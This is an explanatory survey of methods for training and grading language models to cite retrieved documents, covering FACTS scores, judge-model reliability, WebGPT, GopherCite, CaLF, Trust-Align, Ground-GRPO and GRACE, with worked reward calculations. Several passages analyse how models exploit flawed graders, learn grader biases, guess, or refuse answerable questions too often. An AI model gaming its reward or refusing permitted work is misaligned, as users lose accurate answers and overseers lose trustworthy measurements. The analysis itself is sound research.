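| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |

Newer models did not always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro led the wider FACTS suite, which also tests memory, web search and questions about images, but it scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

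The newest figures, from March 2026, are for the whole suite. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead with an average of 67.71%, including 85.56% on search and 78.93% on memory. If the average still weights the same four tests equally, its grounding and image scores must add up to about 106, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model therefore probably did worse on grounding, images or both.

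Google runs the benchmark, and its models hold three of the top four places for grounding. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* therefore recommends caution about the rankings and calls for independent replication. It also credits the researchers with documenting their methods and keeping part of the test private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

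### How reliable are the graders?

Gao and colleagues compared the entailment model's results with human annotators' judgments. They matched in 85.1% of cases for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

Human and automatic scores agreed much more closely on average than on individual judgments. On ASQA, ChatGPT's answers had a citation recall of 74.7 when people scored them and 75.3 under ALCE, presumably because wrong passes and wrong fails largely cancelled out. An entailment model of this quality can be used to rank systems, but it isn't reliable enough to determine whether a particular citation supports its claim.

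Statements that need several documents are harder to grade because the entailment model has to read all the cited passages at once and combine them. *ALiiCE* describes a case where the joined passages exceeded the model's input limit, so the model could lose some of the evidence. This is a serious weakness because such statements are also more likely to have incomplete citations. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using questions whose supporting documents they already know, as Buchmann and Gurevych do in their CiteControl benchmark.

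Judge models can usually read much longer inputs than entailment models. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), some researchers propose using judge models instead, which could make the checks more accurate and flexible. But the survey still treats human evaluation as the gold standard, and the FACTS results support this.

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. The precision and recall they report imply that people considered 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded. The same figures reveal how many mistakes each judge made:

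| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The new judges catch more ungrounded responses than the old ones, but they are still poor at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of them. GPT-5 caught two-thirds but also wrongly failed more than a quarter of the grounded responses. When either judge failed a response, people disagreed more than half the time.

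Cheng and colleagues chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses, rather than by how often they agreed with people. That seems right, since a judge that passes everything is useless but would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%). Both judges scored only about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1.

The choice of judges also affects the scores considerably. On average, the three original judges passed 86% of these responses and the two new ones passed 70%, while people passed 79%. Published scores fell by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from version 1. The version 2 scores are 74.2% for Pro and 69.9% for Flash. The preview may have differed from the final model,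 but the change of judges alone could explain most of the drop.

A score of 74.2% therefore does not mean that a person would accept 74.2% of the answers. The confidence intervals are only about as wide as random variation among 1,719 examples would make them, so they don't account for mistakes by the judges.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research on this bias as their reason for using more than one judge, but they don't measure it in their own benchmark. The scores are ambiguous evidence of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 came second and third in a test that they graded, which is consistent with the bias, but GPT-5.1 and o3, which come from the same company as GPT-5, did badly.

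If one of two judges favors answers from its own model family, averaging their scores would only halve that bias. The bias would put Claude models at a disadvantage, because none of the judges since version 2 has been a Claude model. A direct test would use human ratings to compare a judge's mistakes on its own family's answers with its mistakes on other models' answers.

### What happens when the grader supplies the reward?

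A grading mistake in a benchmark makes the score less accurate, but the same mistake in training changes what the model learns. Sim and colleagues use an entailment model to decide whether an answer gets the reward for citations. If the entailment model wrongly accepts a certain kind of citation, training makes that kind more common.

The museum question shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose again that two of the model's eight answers cite [2][4] and the other six cite only [4]. With a correct checker, the complete answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the incomplete ones have −0.58.

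If the entailment model wrongly classifies [4] alone as sufficient support, even though [4] never identifies Dorvik as the capital, ALCE's rule counts [2] as irrelevant because the other citation appears to be enough without it. The precision of [2][4] falls to 1/2, while the precision of [4] rises to 1. With precision as the reward, the group's mean is 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.217. The complete answers now have an advantage of −1.73 and the incomplete ones +0.58, which are the earlier values with the signs reversed. This one kind of error therefore makes the reward favor answers that omit a document the reader needs.

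Consistent scoring mistakes do more harm than random ones because they push the model in the same direction every time, rather than in different directions over many questions.

Gao and colleagues saw a mild form of this without any training. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as scored by an entailment model. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points on the entailment model's scores but only 4.6 points on human ratings, so almost half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the entailment model overrated. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the score much more strongly than choosing the best of four answers does, so the gap could be larger.

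An evaluator will not notice this gap if the same kind of grader also scores the finished model. Sim and colleagues report their results in Trust-Score, which, like their reward, relies on an entailment model for citations. To measure how much of such an improvement is real, evaluators have to check a sample of the answers by hand, or at least use a grader that played no part in the training.

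## How do examples and human preferences teach a model to cite?

WebGPT and GopherCite learned to cite from human demonstrations and judgements, before developers used automatic graders to supply a reward. Later methods increasingly used a program or a stronger language model to do that work.

### Human demonstrations and comparisons

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. Each quote command stored an extract with its page title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts. The extracts were mainly for the people grading the answers, who could use them to judge accuracy without doing their own research.

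People provided about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions in the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers. Almost all the questions came from ELI5. Nakano and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer a to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

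where σ is the same logistic function as in DPO. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

Developers can use such a score in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to raise it. Rejection sampling leaves the parameters alone, has the model write several answers, and returns the one with the highest score. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred the answer from reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and combining the two methods brought no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that extra attempts let the model visit more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. But the model has to write 64 answers to every question, which takes more computation.

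People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The first figure suggests that the comparisons taught the model something that imitation alone would not have. Neither figure measures citation quality, because the graders also considered coherence and usefulness, and they did not see the citations when judging against the Reddit answers.

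In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) directly measured whether sources supported a model's answers. Their system, GopherCite, used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model and pages from Google Search. It wrote a claim, a document's title and a quotation from that document, separated by fixed punctuation. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", and the quotation was the sentence that introduces the dog. A reader can check a quotation much faster than a whole page, and software can force the model to copy it exactly.

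GopherCite writes the claim first, then chooses a quotation to fit it. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim.

Menick and colleagues generated the example answers for GopherCite by prompting Gopher, rather than having people write them. Human raters picked about 5,000 good ones from tens of thousands of candidates for the first round of fine-tuning. Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to verify it. They also chose the better of two answers, and Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 such pairs. The raters and the reward model saw only the quotation from each document, so neither could tell whether the surrounding text changed its meaning.

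These are the percentages of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several* | 74.8 | 66.9 |

*Best of 64 on Natural Questions and best of 16 on ELI5.

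The reference answers supplied with Natural Questions scored 83.5%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of about six to eight points, so the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% may be chance. The benefit of choosing among many answers is much too large to be chance.

GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to abstain. If its answer scored below a threshold, it replied "I don't know". When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose to over 90% on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5.

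This kind of abstention also blocks good answers. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, a model that answers them all gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while one that attempts only 70 gives about 63 good and 7 bad. The threshold therefore blocks about 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. It does better on ELI5, where it blocks about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

The threshold also relies on the reward model's prediction of what a rater would accept, which is different from whether the documents contain the answer. A rater may accept a clear quotation from an unreliable page. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues found no improvement in truthfulness, even though GopherCite supported its claims at a high rate.

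### Machine-made examples

Human ratings are expensive, so the next methods had models write the examples and used automatic filters to remove the bad ones. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, used a factual consistency model as the filter. This is a close relative of an entailment model, and it estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. Their method, CaLF, starts from only four cited answers and repeats three steps:

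1. The language model writes varied answers to a collection of questions. CaLF also makes copies with some of the citation numbers swapped.
2. The consistency model scores each answer for citation recall, citation precision and correctness. CaLF discards any answer that falls below a threshold on one of them.
3. The language model trains on the answers that remain.

The loop ends when the share of answers that pass stops rising. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

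CaLF also changes the training loss. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, while CaLF minimises

loss = −(1/n) Σ wₜ log p(yₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, p(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to token t, and wₜ is larger for tokens that had more influence on the consistency model's verdict. In a sentence about who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name counts for more than "of" or "was". Citation numbers always get the full weight of 1.

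On ASQA, MistralOrca 7B had a citation F1 of 55.6 with prompting, 62.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples, and 81.5 with CaLF. CaLF's filter was different from the entailment model that ALCE uses for scoring. Human ratings of 90 answers from each model also showed a gain, with a citation F1 of 91.5 for CaLF and 72.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Aly and colleagues also tested using the same model as both filter and grader. They tried four filters in a simplified version of CaLF. The grader, ALCE's entailment model, produced the highest citation F1, 81.9, when used as the filter. Two of the other filters did better on an independent test of factual consistency, but the better of those two produced an F1 of only 77.7. Aly and colleagues think the trained model probably learned the grader's biases.

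A model trained with CaLF has no way of learning to abstain. On ELI5, where a weak search method often returned poor passages, the model kept to those passages and wrote less informative answers. Raters gave its answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.13 for ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping to the passages is better than filling gaps from parametric memory, but under the strict rule the model should often have abstained.

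Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) reversed GopherCite's order in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. Their method, FRONT, makes the model copy supporting quotes before it writes the answer. For the Tarvenia question, it would first quote "Dorvik is the capital of Tarvenia" from [2] and the reopening date from [4], then write a sentence that cites both. The quotes put each document number next to the relevant text, so the model does not have to find that text again thousands of tokens back.

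ChatGPT produced the training examples by answering real Google queries from five retrieved documents and then extracting the quotes that supported each statement. Automatic filters left nearly 8,000 examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on these, then used DPO to keep its answers consistent with its quotes. In each preference pair, both responses began with the same good quotes. The preferred response continued with ChatGPT's answer, and the rejected one with a weaker model's answer. Because the shared quotes cancel in the DPO loss, this stage trains the model to follow its quotes but not to choose better ones.

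With Llama 2 7B, FRONT improved citation quality on ALCE by an average of 14.21% over the other methods and surpassed ChatGPT. But one of the filters removed answers that ChatGPT judged uninformative, which probably included most refusals. This would explain why FRONT answered every question when Song and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 7B.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

A preference between two answers does not show which sentence or citation made the difference. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, a separate team, therefore split the reward into three parts:

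- **Correctness:** Each item on a list of expected facts earns +0.2 if the answer contains it and −0.2 if not. The model receives the total at the end of the answer.
- **Citation recall:** Each sentence earns +0.2 if its cited passages together support it and −0.2 if not. The model receives this at the end of the sentence.
- **Citation precision:** Each citation earns +0.2 if it is relevant and −0.2 if not. The model receives this at the citation's closing bracket.

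Suppose the model answers the Tarvenia question in two sentences: "Dorvik is the capital of Tarvenia [2]. The city museum in Dorvik reopened in 2019 [3]." The expected fact is 2019, and [3] is the document about railways.

| Place in the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Citation [2] | +0.2 |
| End of the first sentence | +0.2 |
| Citation [3] | −0.2 |
| End of the second sentence | −0.2 |
| End of the answer | +0.2 |

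The rewards add up to +0.2. If the model received only this total at the end of the answer, the score would not distinguish the good citation from the bad one. Separate rewards place the penalty at the citation that caused it.

Fine-grained rewards help rejection sampling in a different way, by letting the search replace a bad second sentence without losing a good first one. Rejection sampling produces training examples here, so extra samples are needed only during training, whereas WebGPT generated them for every question. With a single score, the model writes 16 complete answers and trains on the best. With fine-grained rewards, it keeps up to eight partial answers, writes two possible next sentences for each, and again keeps the eight with the highest rewards.

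All the trained models in the next table began as Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT.

| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's examples only | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| + reinforcement learning, single score | 75.8 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| + reinforcement learning, fine-grained | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| + rejection sampling, single score | 74.9 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
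| + rejection sampling, fine-grained | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| + both, fine-grained | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |

Fine-grained rewards helped both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, but they helped rejection sampling more. With them, rejection sampling did better than reinforcement learning on these two datasets, as it had in WebGPT, and rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning did best. With a single score, neither method was clearly better. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, all the gains were small.

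The table also shows how much the model learned from examples alone. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B had a citation recall of about 14 on both datasets. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's examples raised this to 74.8 on ASQA. The rewards added only another three points on ASQA, but 11 on ELI5.

The model needed rewards for both correctness and citations. When Huang and colleagues kept only the correctness reward, answers grew longer and citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 49.5. With only the citation rewards, recall rose from 77.7 to 79.4, but the model included fewer of the expected facts. On QAMPARI, the share it included fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

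The gains in the table may be somewhat too high, because the same entailment model supplied both the rewards and the final citation scores. Huang and colleagues also read 30 of the best model's answers, and their percentages imply that they found 19 citation errors. Most of these errors (12) were misread passages, while six were redundant citations and one was a mixed-up document number.

### Learning from rejected answers

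Trust-Align, the training method that Song and colleagues published with Trust-Score, uses DPO with rejected answers chosen for particular errors. They started with about 10,000 questions and combined them with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents, which produced about 70,000 cases. Some had only documents that resembled the question without answering it, so the correct response was to refuse. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B then answered all the cases and made at least one of these errors in 40,985 of them:

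| Error | Responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inaccurate claims | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Citations that do not support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |
| Refusing an answerable question | 8,786 | 0.50 |

A response's severity is the sum of each of its errors' weight times extent. For the two citation errors, the extents are 1 minus citation precision and 1 minus citation recall. The museum answer "2019 [4]" has zero precision and zero recall, so its severity is 0.34 + 0.26 = 0.60. The answer "2019 [2][3][4]" has a precision of 2/3 and full recall, so its severity is 0.34 × 1/3, or about 0.11.

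Song and colleagues kept roughly the worst half of the responses, giving about 19,000 preference pairs. This selection favours gross errors over subtle ones such as a single redundant citation. To write the preferred answers, GPT-4 combined claims known to be correct, with their citations, into fluent text. For unanswerable questions, the preferred answer was a standard refusal.

Trust-Align beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. These are the Trust-Scores for Llama 3 8B:

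| Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 56.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 66.5 | 51.0 | 44.8 |
| Trust-Align (DPO) | 69.2 | 55.0 | 44.9 |

The model already had most of its lead over FRONT after supervised fine-tuning. DPO most clearly improved citations, raising citation F1 on ASQA from 81.0 to 88.3. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions, which taught the model to refuse, from the training data, it answered every test question and its Trust-Score on ASQA fell to 59.0.

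However, the method teaches some models to refuse too often. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions outside the training data, the trained Llama 3 8B answered 16.4% and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered 7.2%. About 31% of the questions were answerable, judging by the score of a model that answers everything. The larger model answered at most about half of the questions it could have answered, and the smaller one less than a quarter. Both still had higher Trust-Scores than FRONT, which is a reason to look at the share of questions answered as well as the score.

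### Which words to cite, and which statements need a citation

The methods so far usually cite whole passages and expect a citation on every sentence. Two later papers question these conventions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, train models to cite parts of sentences. In their example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the date never names the reef and goes on to list threats to it, so citing the whole sentence gives the reader both too little and too much. Their guidelines call for citing the clause with the date and the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

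The researchers labelled 800 examples by hand. Half of these needed several separate pieces of text, partly because the chosen source questions included multi-step ones. They also had language models generate more examples and trained a small model to filter them. The final models learned from 500 hand-labelled examples and 1,000 generated ones.

Chen and colleagues evaluate a citation by its similarity to the hand-labelled one and by a score from GPT-4o. These are reasonable checks on whether the model learned the guidelines, but word overlap can miss a serious failure, since a citation that omits only the reef's name would still share most of its words with the correct one. A more direct test would measure how quickly and accurately readers can verify an answer.

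Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, studied which statements people want a citation for. They paired Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged for various problems and asked 402 people which sentence in each pair should have a citation. After quality checks, 2,596 judgements remained. People most often chose medical statements, picking them over vaguely worded ones 75.9% of the time.

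Eleven models were given the same choices as people. DeepSeek Chat agreed with people most often, 62.7% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 61.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Most models were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed". People chose these 58.7% of the time, and Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time. Ando and Harada attribute the models' higher rates to the large amount of Wikipedia text in training data. The models were less likely than people to choose sentences with numbers or personal names, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose sentences with numbers at nearly the same rate as people.

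They then trained five models with DPO on about half of the pairs. Relative to each model's starting point, agreement improved by 9.1% for Llama 3B, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 11.8% for Llama 1B, which had started at the level of guessing. It fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B and 0.2% for Mistral Small.

It is hard to tell how much the models can still improve, because only one person judged each pair and the data do not show how often two people would agree. If two people would agree only 65% of the time, the best models have little room left to improve. The judges also saw the sentences without their articles. A reader checking a lease may want different citations from a reader browsing Wikipedia. For a grounded system, preferences like these are more useful for deciding which citations to display than which statements need support, since the strict rule requires support for every statement.

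### What do these methods cost?

| Method | Human labels | Stronger or outside models |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | None |
| GopherCite | 33,242 rated pairs, plus ratings of candidate examples | None |
| CaLF | Four cited answers, plus existing lists of expected facts | None, apart from the filter |
| FRONT | Existing labels for citation support | ChatGPT writes the answers and extracts the quotes |
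| Fine-grained rewards | Existing lists of expected facts | ChatGPT writes the first examples |
| Trust-Align | Existing reference claims | GPT-4 writes the preferred answers |
| Sub-sentence citations | 800 labelled examples | Several models generate further examples |
| Citation preferences | 2,596 judged pairs | None |

These methods save less human work than they appear to, because CaLF, fine-grained rewards and Trust-Align all rely on datasets in which people had already written down what a good answer contains. A law firm that wants to train a model on its own leases would have to write this information itself. Methods that need less human labelling can also need more computing. CaLF took almost 14 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with about one hour for ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples.

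Using a stronger model as the teacher saves people from writing the training answers, but its mistakes become training targets if the filter misses them. Trust-Align limits this risk by giving GPT-4 the correct claims in advance. A model can learn to cite better than its teacher. The model trained with fine-grained rewards overtook ChatGPT in citation quality on both ASQA and ELI5, though it included fewer of the expected facts than ChatGPT on ELI5.

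A model may also learn what a cited answer looks like without learning to choose the right source. Aly and colleagues took CaLF's answers on ASQA and changed every citation to [1]. Citation recall fell from 84.1 to 49.0, so a model that always cited [1] would still get more than half the score, presumably because the search engine tends to put the most useful passage first. Shuffling the documents, as Song and colleagues did in their training data, removes the advantage of always citing [1].

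Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in their best model, which sometimes answered from parametric memory and cited an irrelevant passage when none of the retrieved passages was relevant. Training rewarded the model for including expected facts and citing well, but not for declining to answer. Trust-Align's refusals give a model a better response in this situation.

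## How does reinforcement learning reward grounded answers?

*RSAT* (2026) shows why developers add reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning. It trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite the relevant cells. After supervised fine-tuning, about 99% of the citations were valid, but the models' faithfulness to the cited evidence averaged about 22%. *RSAT* therefore trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

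What a model learns from GRPO depends on the reward, so the reward has to check content, citations and abstention. Ground-GRPO adds up the results of its checks, while GRACE runs its checks in order and stops at the first failure.

### Ground-GRPO

Sim and colleagues train their models in two stages. In stage one, every question is answerable, and a response can earn three kinds of reward:

- **Format:** The response must put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags. It earns 1 point for the correct layout and up to 1 more for using each of the four tags exactly once.
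- **Answer:** A statement that contains the known answer earns 0.5.
- **Citation:** If a statement contains the known answer, it earns another 0.5 for a correct citation and loses 0.5 for an incorrect one. An entailment model decides which it is.

A response with the wrong layout earns only the points for its tags. For the Tarvenia museum question, whose known answer is 2019, one-sentence responses with the correct layout score as follows:

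| Response | Format | Answer | Citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…2019 [2][4]" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "…2019 [4]" | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| "…2011 [1]" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The citation penalty cancels the reward for the answer, so a correct date with an inadequate citation earns no more than a wrong date. This keeps the model from being rewarded for answers that a reader cannot verify. But a nearly complete answer gets the same reward as one about the wrong museum. The reward also doesn't depend on citations for statements that don't contain the known answer, so a model could add a sentence about Tarvenia's railways with a useless citation without reducing its reward.

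In stage two, half of the questions are unanswerable, and the reward includes a refusal score. A program compares the response with a standard refusal and treats a similarity above 0.85 as a refusal. The totals for a one-sentence response with the correct layout are now:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | 2.85 to 3.0 |
| Wrong answer, or right answer with a bad citation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
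| Right answer with a good citation | 3.5 | Not possible |

This reward enforces the strict rule because an answer from parametric memory scores at most 2.0 on an unanswerable question, even if it is true. However, a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than a refusal, which creates some incentive to guess.

Sim and colleagues used 300 questions in stage one and 3,000 in stage two, all from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. They trained Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in an instruction-tuned version that answers directly and a reasoning version that writes out its working first. Training raised the Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 points for instruction-tuned ones. The reasoning models gained 8.0 points on answer correctness, 15.2 on refusals and 11.3 on citations. The instruction-tuned models gained most on citations, at 16.4 points.

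Working through the documents before answering plausibly helps a model notice that something is missing. The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence for this than the Llama comparison, because the same Qwen3 model can run with or without written reasoning. The reasoning version of Llama is a different model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so its advantage may come partly from that extra training.

### Where Ground-GRPO made models worse

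Instruction-tuned models improved on average, but there were some failures. Qwen3 4B's Trust-Score on ASQA fell from 58.2 to 55.5, mainly because its answer correctness fell by 11 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 1–4% of the questions to answering all of them. Its refusal score on ASQA was 39.15, which is the score any model gets if it never refuses.

On ExpertQA, which was not used in training, the results for instruction-tuned models varied even more. Qwen3 8B rose from 39.1 to 60.9, but Qwen3 4B fell from 38.1 to 35.2 and Llama from 39.6 to 30.2. One model can therefore learn when to refuse while another, trained with the same reward, learns to answer everything.

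The reasoning models benefited from having both stages. These are their Trust-Scores on ExpertQA:

| Reasoning model | Before training | Stage one only | Stage two only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 47.1 |

Stage one alone made both Qwen models worse, presumably because it included no questions they should refuse. But it prepared all three models for stage two. On the three datasets used in training, two stages beat stage two alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Sim and colleagues argue that learning to answer, cite and refuse all at once gives the model a noisy signal, so it helps to learn answering and citing first. The extra data probably doesn't explain the gain, since it amounts to only 300 questions.

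Sim and colleagues also tried removing the penalty for bad citations, and the models then answered almost every question, probably because attempting an answer now earned more reward on average. For Qwen3 8B, the refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78, again the score for never refusing. The smaller Qwen3 4B changed much less, which Sim and colleagues take as a sign that small models depend less on the penalty. However, the instruction-tuned 4B model already answered at least 98% of questions with the penalty in place, so removing it could hardly make the model refuse less.

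A model's reasoning could also contradict its final response. When asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model worked out from the documents that it was Josef Bican, with 805, but then replied that it could not find an answer. Adding a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the decision to answer improved that consistency by 8% on average but reduced the Trust-Score by about 1.2%.

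For instruction-tuned models, learning from GPT-4's answers in the Trust-Align data usually worked better than Ground-GRPO alone. Trust-Align had over 27,000 training examples, compared with about 3,000 for Ground-GRPO. When Sim and colleagues applied Ground-GRPO after supervised fine-tuning on Trust-Align, scores rose by an average of 4.4% on ELI5 but fell by 9.7% on QAMPARI. The strict reward may have taught the models to list only their one or two highest-confidence answers. Doing the reinforcement learning before the fine-tuning was much worse on average.

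### GRACE's sequence of gates

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the model state whether its documents are sufficient. It is unrelated to the 2026 benchmark for step-by-step reasoning that is also called *GRACE*.

In GRACE, if the model judges the evidence sufficient, it copies the supporting sentences into an evidence block and then answers. If not, it opens a different block to tell the reader that the evidence is insufficient. It may then answer from parametric memory, so GRACE follows the looser rule.

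The reward has three gates:

1. **Format:** A response that follows neither form earns 0, and scoring stops. A valid one earns 0.5.
2. **Decision:** If the model is wrong about whether the evidence is sufficient, scoring stops and the total stays at 0.5. The right decision adds 1.
3. **Content:** A correct declaration of insufficiency finishes with 1.5. A correct decision to answer earns 1.5 plus a score for the quoted evidence and the answer.

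The content score is

α · ROUGE-L(quoted evidence, true evidence) + β · ROUGE-L(model's answer, known answer)

where α and β are fixed weights. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n). It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common.

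The checker is a simple program, so it checks the format first. It can find the model's decision, and compare the evidence and the answer with the reference texts, only if each is in the right block. If the format is wrong, scoring stops, so the response earns no points for its content.

The reward scores the model's decision about whether the documents are sufficient before it scores the answer, because a model can guess correctly without evidence. If the answer were scored first, a lucky guess of "2019" would earn points even when no document identified Tarvenia's capital, and training would make such guesses more common. For the same reason, a model that correctly says the documents are insufficient may still offer an answer from memory, but that answer earns no reward even if it is right.

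### Scoring four answers to the museum question

Suppose the model answers the Tarvenia museum question four times, with all four documents in its context. The true evidence is document [2], which names Dorvik as the capital, followed by document [4], which gives the reopening date. We set both α and β to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, although Zhao, Zhu and colleagues use unequal weights.

**Answer A** quotes both documents and answers "2019". The evidence and the answer match perfectly, so its reward is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5.

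**Answer B** quotes document [1], about the museum in Port Halsa, and answers "2011". The quotation has 15 words and the true evidence has 26. They share the six-word sequence "the city museum in … reopened in", so the quotation scores 12/41, or about 0.29. The answer "2011" scores 0. The total is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 0.29, or about 1.65.

**Answer C** declares the evidence insufficient. This is the wrong decision, so it earns 0.5.

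**Answer D** says "2019" without using either permitted form, so it earns 0.

The mean reward is about 1.16 and the standard deviation is about 0.98, so the advantages are:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: both documents, "2019" | 2.50 | +1.37 |
| B: wrong museum, "2011" | 1.65 | +0.50 |
| C: evidence declared insufficient | 0.50 | −0.68 |
| D: invalid format, "2019" | 0.00 | −1.19 |

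Answer B is wrong, but training would make it more likely. Its advantage is positive because it uses the right format and decides to answer, while half the answers in the group fail at one of those steps. If the other three answers had all been as good as A, B's advantage would have been −1.73. The reward therefore mostly trains format and the decision to answer while the model still often gets them wrong, and trains content more strongly later.

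The content score is a weak check on missing evidence. An answer of "2019" that quotes only document [4] shares 14 words with the 26-word evidence, so its evidence score is 28/40, or 0.70, and its reward is 2.35. Leaving out the document that names the capital lowers the reward by only 0.15. The reward could stay the same if the two sentences counted as separate references, because the method uses the best match when a question has several references.

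If someone deletes document [2], the right decision changes. Answer C now earns 1.5, while any attempt to answer from the documents earns at most 0.5.

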